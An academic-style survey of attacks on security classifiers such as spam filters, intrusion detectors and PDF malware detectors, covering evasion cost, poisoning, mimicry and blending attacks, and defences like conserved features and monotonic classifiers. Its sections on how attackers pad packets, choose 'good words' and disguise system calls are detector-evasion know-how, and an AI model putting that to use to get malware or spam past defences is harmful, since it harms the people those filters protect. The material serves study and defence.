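# Feature robustness, redundancy and dimension in attacks on classifiers

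## What it means for a feature to be robust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In computer security, the classes are usually "legitimate" and "malicious", as in spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers. Each classifier measures a list of properties of the input, called features, such as whether a certain word occurs or how often a certain byte value appears. A learning algorithm uses labelled examples to find a rule that turns these measurements into a decision. The difficulty peculiar to security is that an attacker can change the inputs to make the decision wrong.

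Suppose a spam filter finds the word "lottery" in 60% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The word is an excellent feature by ordinary statistical standards, but a spammer can replace the "o" with a zero at no cost, so that the filter no longer detects it and readers still understand it. The filter also checks whether a message links to a website less than a week old, which is true of 30% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. The website's age separates the classes less well, but the spammer has to buy or keep older domains to change it, which takes money and time.

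"Lottery" is the more discriminative feature, meaning that its values differ more between the classes in unattacked data, but the age of the website is more robust. A robust feature stays discriminative when an attacker with a stated budget tries to change it. The definition needs a budget because almost no feature stays discriminative against an attacker with unlimited means. The budget can limit the number of features changed, the total amount of change, or the change per feature. Studies that seem to disagree about whether more features help a defender have often just measured the budget differently.

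### What the attacker can change, and know

Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The misspelled "lottery" is an evasion attack. Poisoning means changing the training data so that a classifier trained on it makes the errors the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls attacks on the training process "causative" and attacks that don't affect it "exploratory", and much of the older literature uses those terms.

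An attacker can poison a spam filter using features that have nothing to do with spam. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) attacked SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it occurs in spam. Training messages filled with ordinary words led the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the strongest version of the attack made the filter misclassify more than 95% of legitimate mail.

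How much damage an attacker can do also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide this knowledge into four parts, which are the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four, so this case serves as a worst-case test. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier and attacks that, hoping the same attack will work on the original. A "zero-knowledge" attacker can only submit inputs and observe the response, but Biggio and Roli doubt that the knowledge is ever really zero. Padding a program with code that never runs doesn't affect a detector that monitors the program's behavior as it runs, so the attacker must at least know what kind of feature the detector uses.

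### Feature vectors and real objects

Attackers send objects such as emails and files, which belong to what the literature calls the problem space. A feature map turns each object into a vector $x$ of $d$ features, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional feature space. An attack can then be conveniently described as an attempt to move $x$ across the boundary between the classes.

Many objects can share one feature vector. For example, emails with the same words in a different order have the same word counts. Other vectors correspond to no object, since no email contains a word 1.7 times. Nelson gives a mathematical example: if the features of a number $x$ are $x$ and $x^2$, then no number has the feature vector $(1, 7)$. An attacker who computes that $(1, 7)$ would evade the classifier therefore has no input to send.

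A vector may also match real objects that are of no use to the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017, a reissue of a 2014 journal article) describes an intrusion detector whose features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in a network packet. Shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet leaves every feature unchanged but stops the intrusion from working. The shuffled packet is still useful to an attacker who is poisoning the training data and wants samples that resemble an intrusion without triggering an alarm, but not to one who is trying to evade detection and needs the packet to work.

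An analysis that lets the attacker reach any feature vector favors the attacker. If effort is measured the same way, evading the classifier with any vector can't take more effort than evading it with the vector of a working attack. A classifier that looks weak in feature space may therefore be harder to evade in practice.

### Evasion as a minimum-cost problem

Let the classifier compute a score $g(x)$ and label the input legitimate when the score is below zero. Let $c(x', x)$ be the cost of changing a malicious input $x$ into $x'$. The attacker's problem is

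$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < 0.$$

The evasion cost of a malicious sample $x$ is the smallest cost of changing it so that the classifier labels it benign. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues trace this quantity to Lowd and Meek, who called it the minimal adversarial cost. Averaging the evasion cost over malicious samples gives the classifier's hardness of evasion, which can be used to compare classifiers. This average can mislead. If half of all spam can evade a filter with one changed word and the other half needs 99, the filter scores the same as one that always requires 50, but a spammer will prefer the first.

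Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker in a security setting has a budget and will use all of it to make the misclassification as confident as possible, rather than look for the smallest change. They therefore plot performance against the budget. The two descriptions are compatible because, at a fixed decision threshold, an ideal attacker with budget $B$ succeeds on exactly those samples whose evasion cost is within $B$.

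A successful attack puts an upper limit on the minimum effort needed to evade a classifier, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence about that minimum, because the attack itself may have been bad. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity was the reason. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks that used the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, subsequently evaded nonlinear classifiers too, and Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used such an attack against PDF detectors.

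For a linear classifier the minimum has an exact formula. Write $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so the attacker needs the smallest $\delta$ that brings a score of $g(x)$ down to zero (strictly, a hair past it). The answer depends on the cost:

- The ℓ0 cost is the number of features changed.
- The ℓ1 cost is the sum of the absolute changes.
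- The ℓ2 cost is the straight-line distance between the old vector and the new one.
- The ℓ∞ cost is the largest change to any single feature.

The example in the table uses a classifier with weights $w = (4, 2, 2, 1)$ and a malicious input with a score of 18, assuming the features can take any real value.

| Cost | Distance to the boundary | Cheapest change to the four features | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
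| ℓ0 | 1, if any weight is nonzero | −4.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | $\lvert g\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | −4.5, 0, 0, 0 | 4.5 |
| ℓ2 | $\lvert g\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_2$ | −2.88, −1.44, −1.44, −0.72 | 3.6 |
| ℓ∞ | $\lvert g\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_1$ | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 |

Here $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute weight (4), $\lVert w\rVert_2$ the length of the weight vector (5) and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ the sum of the absolute weights (9). When an attack is measured by the sum of its changes (ℓ1), the ∞-norm of the weights applies, because each unit of change lowers the score by at most the largest weight and attackers do best to change only that feature. When an attack is measured by its largest single change (ℓ∞), the 1-norm applies, because attackers can alter all the other features by the same amount without increasing the measured size, so every weight adds to the drop in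 score. Image attacks show the same contrast. Biggio and Roli note that ℓ1 limits lead to a few strongly altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits lead to a faint change spread over the whole picture.

Real features often have a limited range. A word is either present or absent, so the spammer can remove "lottery" only once and, if that is not enough, must move on to the word with the next largest weight. The ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms of the change are then equal, because both count the words changed.

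All four costs treat every feature as equally hard to change, although the word "lottery" is easier to change than the age of a website. A weighted ℓ1 cost accounts for this difference by assigning each feature a cost $a_i$ per unit of change. For real-valued features without limits, the evasion cost becomes $\lvert g\rvert$ divided by the largest value of $\lvert w_i\rvert / a_i$. The attacker changes the feature with the largest ratio, which may not be the one with the largest weight. As the cost of changing a heavily weighted feature falls towards zero, so does the evasion cost of the whole classifier, however well it performs on clean data.

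### Total cost and cost per feature

The table gives total costs, which measure the size of the whole change. A per-feature cost adjusts that size for the number of features, $d$. Dividing by $d$ gives the fraction of features changed for ℓ0 and the average change for ℓ1. For ℓ2, dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the root-mean-square change. The ℓ∞ cost is already a limit on the change to each feature.

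With a fixed set of features, the choice hardly matters, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which of two classifiers is harder to evade. It matters a great deal when the number of features varies. Biggio and colleagues trained two kinds of linear spam filter on 10,000 emails, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000 emails. A simulated spammer with perfect knowledge could insert or disguise any words, up to a maximum number per message. Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well. Under attack, their performance fell at different rates, and one of the 20,000-word filters held up best, but the performance of all eight reached zero at a maximum of between 30 and 50 changed words.

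Filters with large vocabularies were roughly as hard to defeat as those with small ones, or somewhat harder, when measured by the number of words the spammer had to change. But in the same experiment, the spammer had to change at least 3% of a 1,000-word vocabulary and at most 0.25% of a 20,000-word one, so the filter with the larger vocabulary looks at least twelve times weaker when measured by the share of features changed. The number of words is the more sensible measure for spam, because each changed word makes the message less readable, however many others are left alone. A per-feature measure is easier to justify for images, where an attack may be noticed by how visibly each pixel has changed.

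### Redundancy, correlation and dimension

Redundant features carry overlapping information about the class. For example, a door lock might check both face and fingerprint, each of which is strong evidence of a person's identity. An impostor may still need to fake only one of them. Biggio and colleagues tested a common way of combining the two match scores, at a setting that wrongly accepts one impostor in a thousand. An impostor with a perfect copy of the face alone got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone got in about 70% of the time. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption. Still, the second feature protects the lock only if the combining rule can reject someone who matches on the first feature but not on the second.

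The values of correlated features tend to move together in unattacked data. The words "lottery" and "winner" may often occur in the same emails, yet a spammer can delete one and keep the other. The byte frequencies of a packet, by contrast, add up to one, so raising one of them must lower others. When modelling what an attacker can do, Biggio and colleagues list correlated features that "can not be modified independently" among the constraints. This constraint is a claim about the problem space, and a correlation in the data does not establish it by itself.

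The ambient dimension of a data set is the number of input coordinates. Its intrinsic dimension is the smaller number of directions in which real data vary. For example, Nelson's map from $x$ to $(x, x^2)$ produces vectors with two coordinates, but they all lie on a curve, so one number is enough to locate each vector. "More dimensions" can mean an increase in either kind of dimension. Adding $x^3$ as a third coordinate raises the ambient dimension but leaves the intrinsic dimension at one.

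### How the question arose

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters while leaving it readable. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker must send to a classifier to find an evasion that changes the input nearly as little as possible, and how that number grows with the dimension of the feature space. Nelson and colleagues count a family of classifiers as efficiently searchable if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the dimension. They use "hardness" to mean the number of queries needed, not how large the final change to the input must be.

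Nelson wrote that with hundreds of thousands of words as features, even a polynomial number of queries may be unreasonable, and that a real attacker doesn't need the best possible evasion, only one that is good enough. He also listed the choice of features as a direction for research, since its role "remains largely unexplored", and called for features that resist tampering. He was worried about irrelevant features, which add little to detection and which an attacker can easily exploit.

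Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, described broader open problems from a 2012 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and emphasised formal methods with provable security guarantees. Biggio and colleagues returned to features in their 2014 article, asking that selection algorithms weigh "not only the discriminant capability, but also the robustness of features". Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, explicitly linked security to the number of features. They observed that earlier work had mostly devised new learning algorithms, and that only a few authors had considered how a reduced feature set affects a classifier's security against evasion.

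## How attackers imitate legitimate feature values

Mimicry means giving a malicious input the feature values typical of legitimate inputs while keeping its harmful function. Attackers learn what legitimate inputs look like, find features they can shift towards those values without breaking the attack, make the changes, and check that the result is still harmful. Some features can only be increased. For example, a spammer may keep the sales pitch unchanged and add harmless words to the message.

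A minimum-cost attack stops just past the boundary between the classes. Mimicry usually goes further past the boundary and changes the input more, but it requires less knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who copies every feature value the classifier measures from a legitimate input that it accepts will get through without knowing any of its weights.

### Disguising a sequence of system calls

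A host-based intrusion detector monitors the programs on a computer rather than the network traffic. Many early ones tracked system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked a detector called pH. During training, pH records each sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes. Afterwards, it counts the sequences missing from this record and slows the program down as the count rises. Each possible sequence of six calls is in effect a feature, and normal behavior contains few or no unrecorded sequences.

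Wagner and Soto express the condition for mimicry with two sets. Let $A$ be the call sequences that raise no alarm and $M$ the sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack can pass unnoticed exactly when

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset .$$

$M$ is large because an attacker can insert calls that have no effect. pH records that a program made a call, but not the call's arguments or whether it failed. On Linux, Wagner and Soto found only six calls that an attacker couldn't reliably make without effect, and four of those would usually not hinder an attack. They represented $A$ and $M$ as finite automata, which are diagrams of states and permitted steps, and their program could search the overlap in under a second.

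Wagner and Soto trained pH on hundreds of downloads from a file server over two days, then picked an existing attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the attack in its original form. Their first search for a disguised version found nothing, because three of the system calls the attack needed never appeared in normal operation. They therefore replaced the attack with a sequence of eight calls that did comparable damage without those three. The search then found a sequence of more than 130 calls that included these eight and produced no mismatches.

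This was a very large increase in the number of calls, but it carried almost no penalty for the attacker, because pH checks which runs of calls occur and doesn't limit how many calls a program makes. However, Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working attack. They inferred that it would still do harm from what each call does, and they tested only one attack on one program.

### Adding legitimate words to spam

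A spammer who adds words can keep the message intact much more easily. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words it takes to get half of all blocked spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by users, with just under 290,000 features. They set each filter to block 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, though some of that blocked mail was probably mislabelled spam.

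Both filters add up one weight per feature. The first, naive Bayes, gives a word that is present the weight

$$\log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

which is negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The second, a maximum entropy filter, fits all its weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words have negative weights. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already adding random words. The most common words in English helped, but the spammer needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Choosing words that were common in ordinary text and rare in spam worked far better, and amounts to estimating the naive Bayes weights from public data. With the best choice of text, 112 words were enough against naive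 Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where the spammer needed 112 of them, but worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735. Imitating legitimate writing in general can therefore be an inefficient way to attack a particular filter.

A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks does better than one who can't. The simpler of two methods starts with a message that the filter barely classifies as spam, adds one word at a time, and keeps the words that make the filter accept it. The other method also compares these words with each other to find the most effective ones.

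| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table shows two kinds of effort, and the spammer can reduce one by increasing the other. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

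Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test the filters needed fewer words to defeat it than to defeat naive Bayes. Its weights were more extreme, and its single best word supplied 63% of the change in score needed to get the median blocked spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. This agrees with the formulas for linear classifiers, in which a few large weights reduce the number of features an attacker must change.

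The only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. When spammers used up to 100 words from the lists of strongest words, the amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. Both filters recovered fully or almost fully after retraining on messages that contained the attack. Spammers can then look for new words, so this defence works only if the filter is retrained faster than they can find them.

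### Blending network packets into normal traffic

Padding is not enough when the harmful part of an input has unusual feature values. Program code sent over a network contains many bytes that rarely occur in web requests, and changing those bytes would normally break the program. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that encodes the program in bytes typical of normal traffic and includes a small decoder to restore it on the target machine.

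Their target was PAYL, a detector that learns the byte frequencies of normal packets of a given length. If byte $i$ has an average frequency $f_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, a packet with frequencies $p_i$ gets the anomaly score

$$\sum_i \frac{|p_i - f_i|}{\sigma_i + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is a weighted ℓ1 distance between the packet and the average normal packet. A deviation counts for more in a byte whose frequency normally varies little.

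After encoding, the attacker corrects the remaining differences with padding. Suppose byte $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the encoded code, which is $L$ bytes long. Padding can add bytes but can't take any away, so the most overused byte determines how long the result must be to match normal traffic exactly:

$$L' = L \cdot \max_i \frac{q_i}{f_i}.$$

If one byte makes up 20% of the code but 10% of normal traffic, and no other byte is more overused, the attacker has to pad the packet to twice the length of the code to match normal traffic. A better encoding reduces the padding needed.

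Fogla and colleagues collected 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, more than four million packets, and gave the simulated attacker only the last day. The attacker also knew PAYL's algorithm and controlled a computer that already communicated with the target. The attacker's estimate of the byte frequencies stabilized after 8 to 14 normal packets, depending on packet length.

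PAYL caught every attack generated by an existing tool that added padding without choosing an encoding to match normal traffic. The blended attacks evaded PAYL even at a threshold so strict that it flagged one normal packet in ten. At that threshold, five packets of 730 bytes were enough to avoid detection. Splitting the attack over more packets made it harder to detect because each packet had more room for padding.

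### Malicious PDFs and reverse mimicry

A PDF file can also contain material that the program displaying it ignores but a detector counts, so an attacker may be able to raise those counts to legitimate levels without affecting what the file does. PDFrate, a detector that accepted public submissions, computes features from a file's structure and metadata and classifies the file with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees.

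Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), adapting known evasion algorithms to scenarios with different attack strategies. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and detection accuracy. The defence originally proposed for PDFrate worked only against the exact attack the defender had anticipated. Retraining a spam filter on known good words has a similar weakness.

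Mimicry attacks make a malicious input look legitimate, while reverse mimicry adds the harmful part to a legitimate input. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, used reverse mimicry against structural detectors, which examine how a PDF is put together.

A linear classifier shows why this can be easier. Suppose a malicious file scores 18, and anything below zero passes. Ordinary mimicry has to lower the score by more than 18. Now suppose a legitimate file scores −6, and inserting the harmful content changes its features by $\delta$. The attack succeeds if

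$$w \cdot \delta < 6 .$$

If the insertion adds one embedded object with a weight of 4 and changes nothing else, the file scores −2 and passes. The file already has the page structure, fonts and metadata of a legitimate document, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate them.

In reverse mimicry, the finished file may differ from the original malicious file in nearly every feature, so measuring from that original would greatly overstate the attacker's effort. The attacker starts from a legitimate file and makes only the few changes needed to insert the harmful content. A classifier can resist the attack only if those changes outweigh the legitimate features of the rest of the file.

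### Adding a density term to the attack

The attacks so far use knowledge of a particular file format or type of detector. In 2013 Biggio and others described a more general method, which combines mimicry with gradient descent, a search that follows the gradient downhill in small steps. The attacker has an estimate $\hat g$ of the classifier's score, a budget $B$, and $n$ legitimate samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Starting from a malicious input $x$, the attacker looks for

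$$\min_{x'} \; \hat g(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x' - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x', x) \le B .$$

The function $k$ is largest when $x'$ equals a legitimate sample and falls towards zero as the two move apart, at a rate set by the width $h$. The sum is therefore higher where legitimate samples are denser. With $\lambda = 0$ the attacker only lowers the estimated score. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on placing $x'$ among legitimate samples.

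An attacker with perfect knowledge often gains little from the density term, since $\hat g$ is then the real score. The term is more useful when the attacker relies on a substitute classifier. A substitute tends to agree with the real classifier where it had training data, but its scores are unreliable in regions with little data, and gradient descent can easily lead into those regions.

For example, suppose legitimate emails typically contain one link and one image, while spam contains five of each. A substitute classifier trained on a handful of emails uses only the number of links, and accepts any message with fewer than three. A spammer who follows the substitute's gradient cuts the links to two and leaves all five images. Few legitimate emails have that combination, and a real filter that also counts images may well block the message. With the density term, the spammer also removes images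 and ends near one link and one image, where any reasonably accurate filter should accept the message.

In this example, the spammer removes three links without the density term, but must remove eight items to complete the imitation with it. The density term raises the ℓ1 cost but gives the attack a better chance of working on a classifier the attacker has never seen. If the budget allows only three changes, the density term could make the attack fail.

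The density term has a second use against nonlinear classifiers. Gradient descent can get stuck where the classifier's score is nearly flat or has a low point on the malicious side of the boundary. The density term can get the search moving again by pulling it toward nearby legitimate samples, but it can't help much if the starting point is so far from every legitimate sample that the density is flat there too. A high density also doesn't guarantee that the modified input still works, so the attacker has to check that on the real object.

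### Whether richer features stop mimicry

PAYL's single-byte frequencies don't capture the order of bytes, so an obvious improvement is to count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive bytes. Because n-grams overlap, an attacker can't adjust them one by one. The word "banana" contains the 2-grams ba, an, na, an and na. Changing its third letter to "t" gives "batana", which adds at and ta and removes one an and one na. Changing one byte in the middle of a packet affects up to $n$ n-grams. Every added "at" must also be followed by a pair starting with "t", unless the packet ends there.

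Fogla and colleagues tested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes, and found it only marginally better at detecting attacks than the single-byte version. When thresholds were set to flag 1% of normal packets and the attacker used a separate encoding for each packet, the attacker needed three packets of 730 bytes to evade the pair model and two to evade the single-byte model. With packets of 1,460 bytes, the attacker needed two for the pair model and three for the single-byte model.

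The pair model gave attacks higher anomaly scores, but it also gave normal packets higher scores, so its threshold had to be higher. For packets of 418 bytes, the training data contained 4,325 different pairs, but a single packet of that length has only 417 pairs, so even a normal packet must lack at least 90% of the pairs in the profile. More detailed features restrict attackers further only if legitimate inputs are consistent in those details.

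#### A hard problem with easy cases

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied how hard it is in principle to find an encoding that makes an attack pass as normal traffic. They represented the detector as an automaton whose state is the last $n-1$ bytes and whose permitted steps are the n-grams seen in normal traffic. The attacker needs a one-to-one substitution of bytes that makes the automaton accept the encoded attack together with its decoding table.

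Fogla and Lee prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed substitution is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In their proof, they translate 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a detector and an attack, so that finding an encoding would solve the puzzle. They state the same result for an encoding that combines the attack with a repeating key, and argue that allowing a certain fraction of forbidden steps doesn't make the problem easy.

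Strictly, the NP-completeness theorem about substitution applies only to detectors whose alphabet can grow. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, but the proof uses two of a byte's 256 values for each variable, so it covers puzzles with at most 128 variables. Even with ordinary bytes, there are far too many possible substitutions to try them all.

In the same paper, Fogla and Lee found good encodings quickly. For single bytes, a commercial optimization program took 6.5 seconds on average on a laptop processor of the time and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. For pairs, they started with a random encoding and repeatedly made the single change that helped most, restarting part of the search when it got stuck, which took about ten minutes. With thresholds that flagged 1% of normal packets, the smallest successful attack was 1,460 bytes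 against the single-byte model and 2,190 bytes, or 50% more, against the pair model.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because NP-completeness is a claim about the hardest cases. The detectors in the proof permit only a few carefully chosen paths, but a detector trained on real traffic has to permit many, or it would keep flagging legitimate packets. In the 730-byte profile, normal traffic used 90 different bytes and 3,791 of the 8,100 pairs those bytes could form.

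The attacker can also succeed with much less than the theorem requires. An encoding doesn't have to be perfect if the detector tolerates some deviation. An attacker who can't find an encoding for a given packet can change the packet length, divide the attack differently or use another kind of encoding. A defender would need evidence that typical attacks on the trained detector are hard before relying on computational hardness, and Fogla and Lee's experiments suggest that they aren't.

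#### Keeping part of the features secret

Anagram, a detector from 2006, uses longer n-grams. It stores the ones that occur in normal traffic and scores a packet by the share of its n-grams that aren't stored. An attacker can still lower that share by padding the packet with familiar sequences. A randomized version of Anagram therefore tests separate parts of the packet, chosen with a secret pattern, so that the attacker doesn't know which padding will be scored with the harmful part.

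Fogla and colleagues proposed another secret, the gap between the two bytes in each pair that a detector counts. The defender would choose this gap of $\nu$ bytes at random before training. With $\nu = 2$, the detector would pair the first letter of "banana" with the fourth, the second with the fifth, and the third with the sixth. Several models with different gaps would examine each packet, and an attacker would need to evade all or most of them at once. McPAD, a later detector, combines models of this kind. Fogla and colleagues called their early results promising, but noted that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of models.

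Both designs deprive the attacker of the perfect knowledge that made PAYL so easy to evade by blending. If the secret stays fixed, though, an attacker who can see which packets get through may gradually work it out, or may find a packet that satisfies every likely choice of secret. Lowd and Meek had the same objection to spam filters that deliberately misclassify messages at random with a fixed probability, because the spammer can send more test messages and average out the errors. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make, as well as how many bytes are changed.

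#### Measuring something the attack needs

Richer features did restrict Wagner and Soto's attacker in one respect. Three calls in the original attack never occurred in normal operation, so filler could not hide them, and the attacker had to drop them and do damage in a different way. Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors also record the arguments of system calls and the errors they return. This would expose much of the filler, because many of the inserted calls are meant to fail so that they have no effect.

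Fogla and colleagues similarly suggested using detectors that look for executable code in a packet, or analyse what its instructions do, instead of counting bytes. A blended packet still has to contain a working decoder, however normal its byte frequencies are. Analysing instructions takes more computing time than counting bytes, a serious drawback for a detector that has to keep up with a fast network.

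## Choosing features that are hard to change

A defender can look for the decoder in a blended packet because the attacker can't do without it. Features can also be hard to change because they can move in only one direction, or because someone other than the attacker controls them. The table gives examples for malware, network attacks, and purchases with a stolen card.

| Why the feature is hard to change | Malware | Network attack | Stolen card |
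|---|---|---|---|
| The harm depends on it | Ransomware has to read and write most of the victim's files | The traffic has to reach the victim's address | The goods have to go somewhere the thief can collect them |
| It moves one way | A program can drop a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily get one | Padding adds bytes but can't remove those the attack needs | The thief can make more purchases but can't erase earlier ones |
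| The attacker doesn't control it | How many other computers have run the program | The size of the server's replies | The owner's past spending |

Attackers can sometimes get around these obstacles. A thief can't change the owner's past spending, but one who knows about it can buy similar things. An attacker may be able to make a server's replies larger by requesting larger pages.

A weighted ℓ1 cost can describe a one-way feature if it has two prices, $a_i^+$ for raising feature $i$ by one unit and $a_i^-$ for lowering it. To reduce a linear classifier's score, an attacker lowers features with positive weights and raises features with negative ones. If the features have no limits, the evasion cost is

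$$\frac{g(x)}{\max\left(\max_{w_i>0}\frac{w_i}{a_i^-},\;\max_{w_i<0}\frac{|w_i|}{a_i^+}\right)} .$$

A feature that is easy to raise but hard to lower is safe with a positive weight and dangerous with a negative one. If a feature is easy to move in both directions, the defender can remove it or spread its weight over other features.

### Conserved features in PDF files

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function. They studied PDF detectors with yes-or-no features, most of which record whether a file has an object at a particular place in its structure.

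They identified conserved features by experiment. Their program deletes the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and opens each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors for malicious behavior. If the behavior continues, the attack doesn't depend on the deleted object, and the program rules that object out. It then replaces each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and tests the file again. The program lists a feature as conserved for that file only if both deletion and replacement stop the attack. Because malicious files differ, the program merges their lists and drops any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in.

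This left 8 of the 6,087 features in a detector called SL2013, and 7 of the 961 in its successor, Hidost. About half of them involve JavaScript, which malicious PDFs often use to run their code. Another is the object that leads to the document's pages. It is very robust but almost useless for telling the classes apart, because practically every PDF contains it. The author field, by contrast, separates the classes well because many attackers don't bother to fill it in, but it stops working once they do.

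Ordinary statistical selection favors features like the author field. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to reduce a linear version of SL2013 to 8 features, only 3 of those 8 were conserved features. To include all 8 conserved features, the method had to keep 510.

The detectors were tested against EvadeML, an automated attack that inserts, deletes and swaps PDF objects over many generations and uses a sandbox to check that the file still works. It succeeded on 84 of 100 malicious files against the original SL2013, and on none against a version that used only the 8 conserved features. But that version was much less accurate on unattacked files. When set to wrongly flag 4% of legitimate files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. Checking only whether a file contained JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate.

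Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones in training. They simulated attacks on the feature vectors, added the results to the training data as malicious examples, retrained the detector, and repeated the process. From a malicious vector $x_M$, the simulated attacker looks for

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every conserved feature } i,$$

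where $f$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the price of changes. In effect, conserved features have an infinite price and all the others cost the same. Without the constraint, the simulated attacker can evade the detector by deleting the script that makes the file dangerous, and the detector then learns to flag files that do no harm.

The table shows how often EvadeML succeeded against each version.

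| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated attacks | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| Hidost | 98% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

Fixing the conserved features also reduced accuracy on unattacked files less than retraining without the constraint did, though it still lowered accuracy somewhat at very low false-alarm rates.

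Retraining on EvadeML itself looks about as good in the table, but it didn't protect the detectors against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, succeeded every time against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML, but never against those trained with conserved features fixed.

### Classifiers that added content can't fool

Few features are as hard to change as the conserved ones, but many are hard to change in one direction. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) sorted the features of Windows programs by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them. They discarded features that were easy to change in both directions, such as names in a file's header, and coded the rest so that the easy change was always from 0 to 1.

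To do this, Incer and colleagues had to redesign some features. The signature feature equals 1 when a trusted company's signature is missing, because removing a signature is easy. They replaced the number of files a program opens with a series of yes-or-no features (at least 2, at least 4, at least 8 and so on), because a program can easily open extra files but may need the ones it already opens. A program can load a library at startup or while running, and an attacker can swap one method for the other, so they merged the two into a single feature.

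They then trained a monotonic classifier, which is one whose score $f$ never falls when a feature rises. The proof that added content can't evade it takes two lines:

1. Adding content changes $x$ into some $x'$ with $x_i \le x'_i$ for every feature $i$.
2. Since $f$ is monotonic, $f(x) \le f(x')$, so if $x$ was above the detection threshold, $x'$ is too.

The proof assumes that the attacker can only make additions, but it doesn't limit how much the attacker adds. Evasion is therefore impossible no matter how many features the attacker changes, or how large the change is in total or per feature.

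A linear classifier is monotonic if it has no negative weights. Lowd and Meek's spammers got past filters by adding words with negative weights, so a filter without such weights would be immune to that attack. But it couldn't use everyday words as evidence that a friend's email mentioning a lottery is legitimate.

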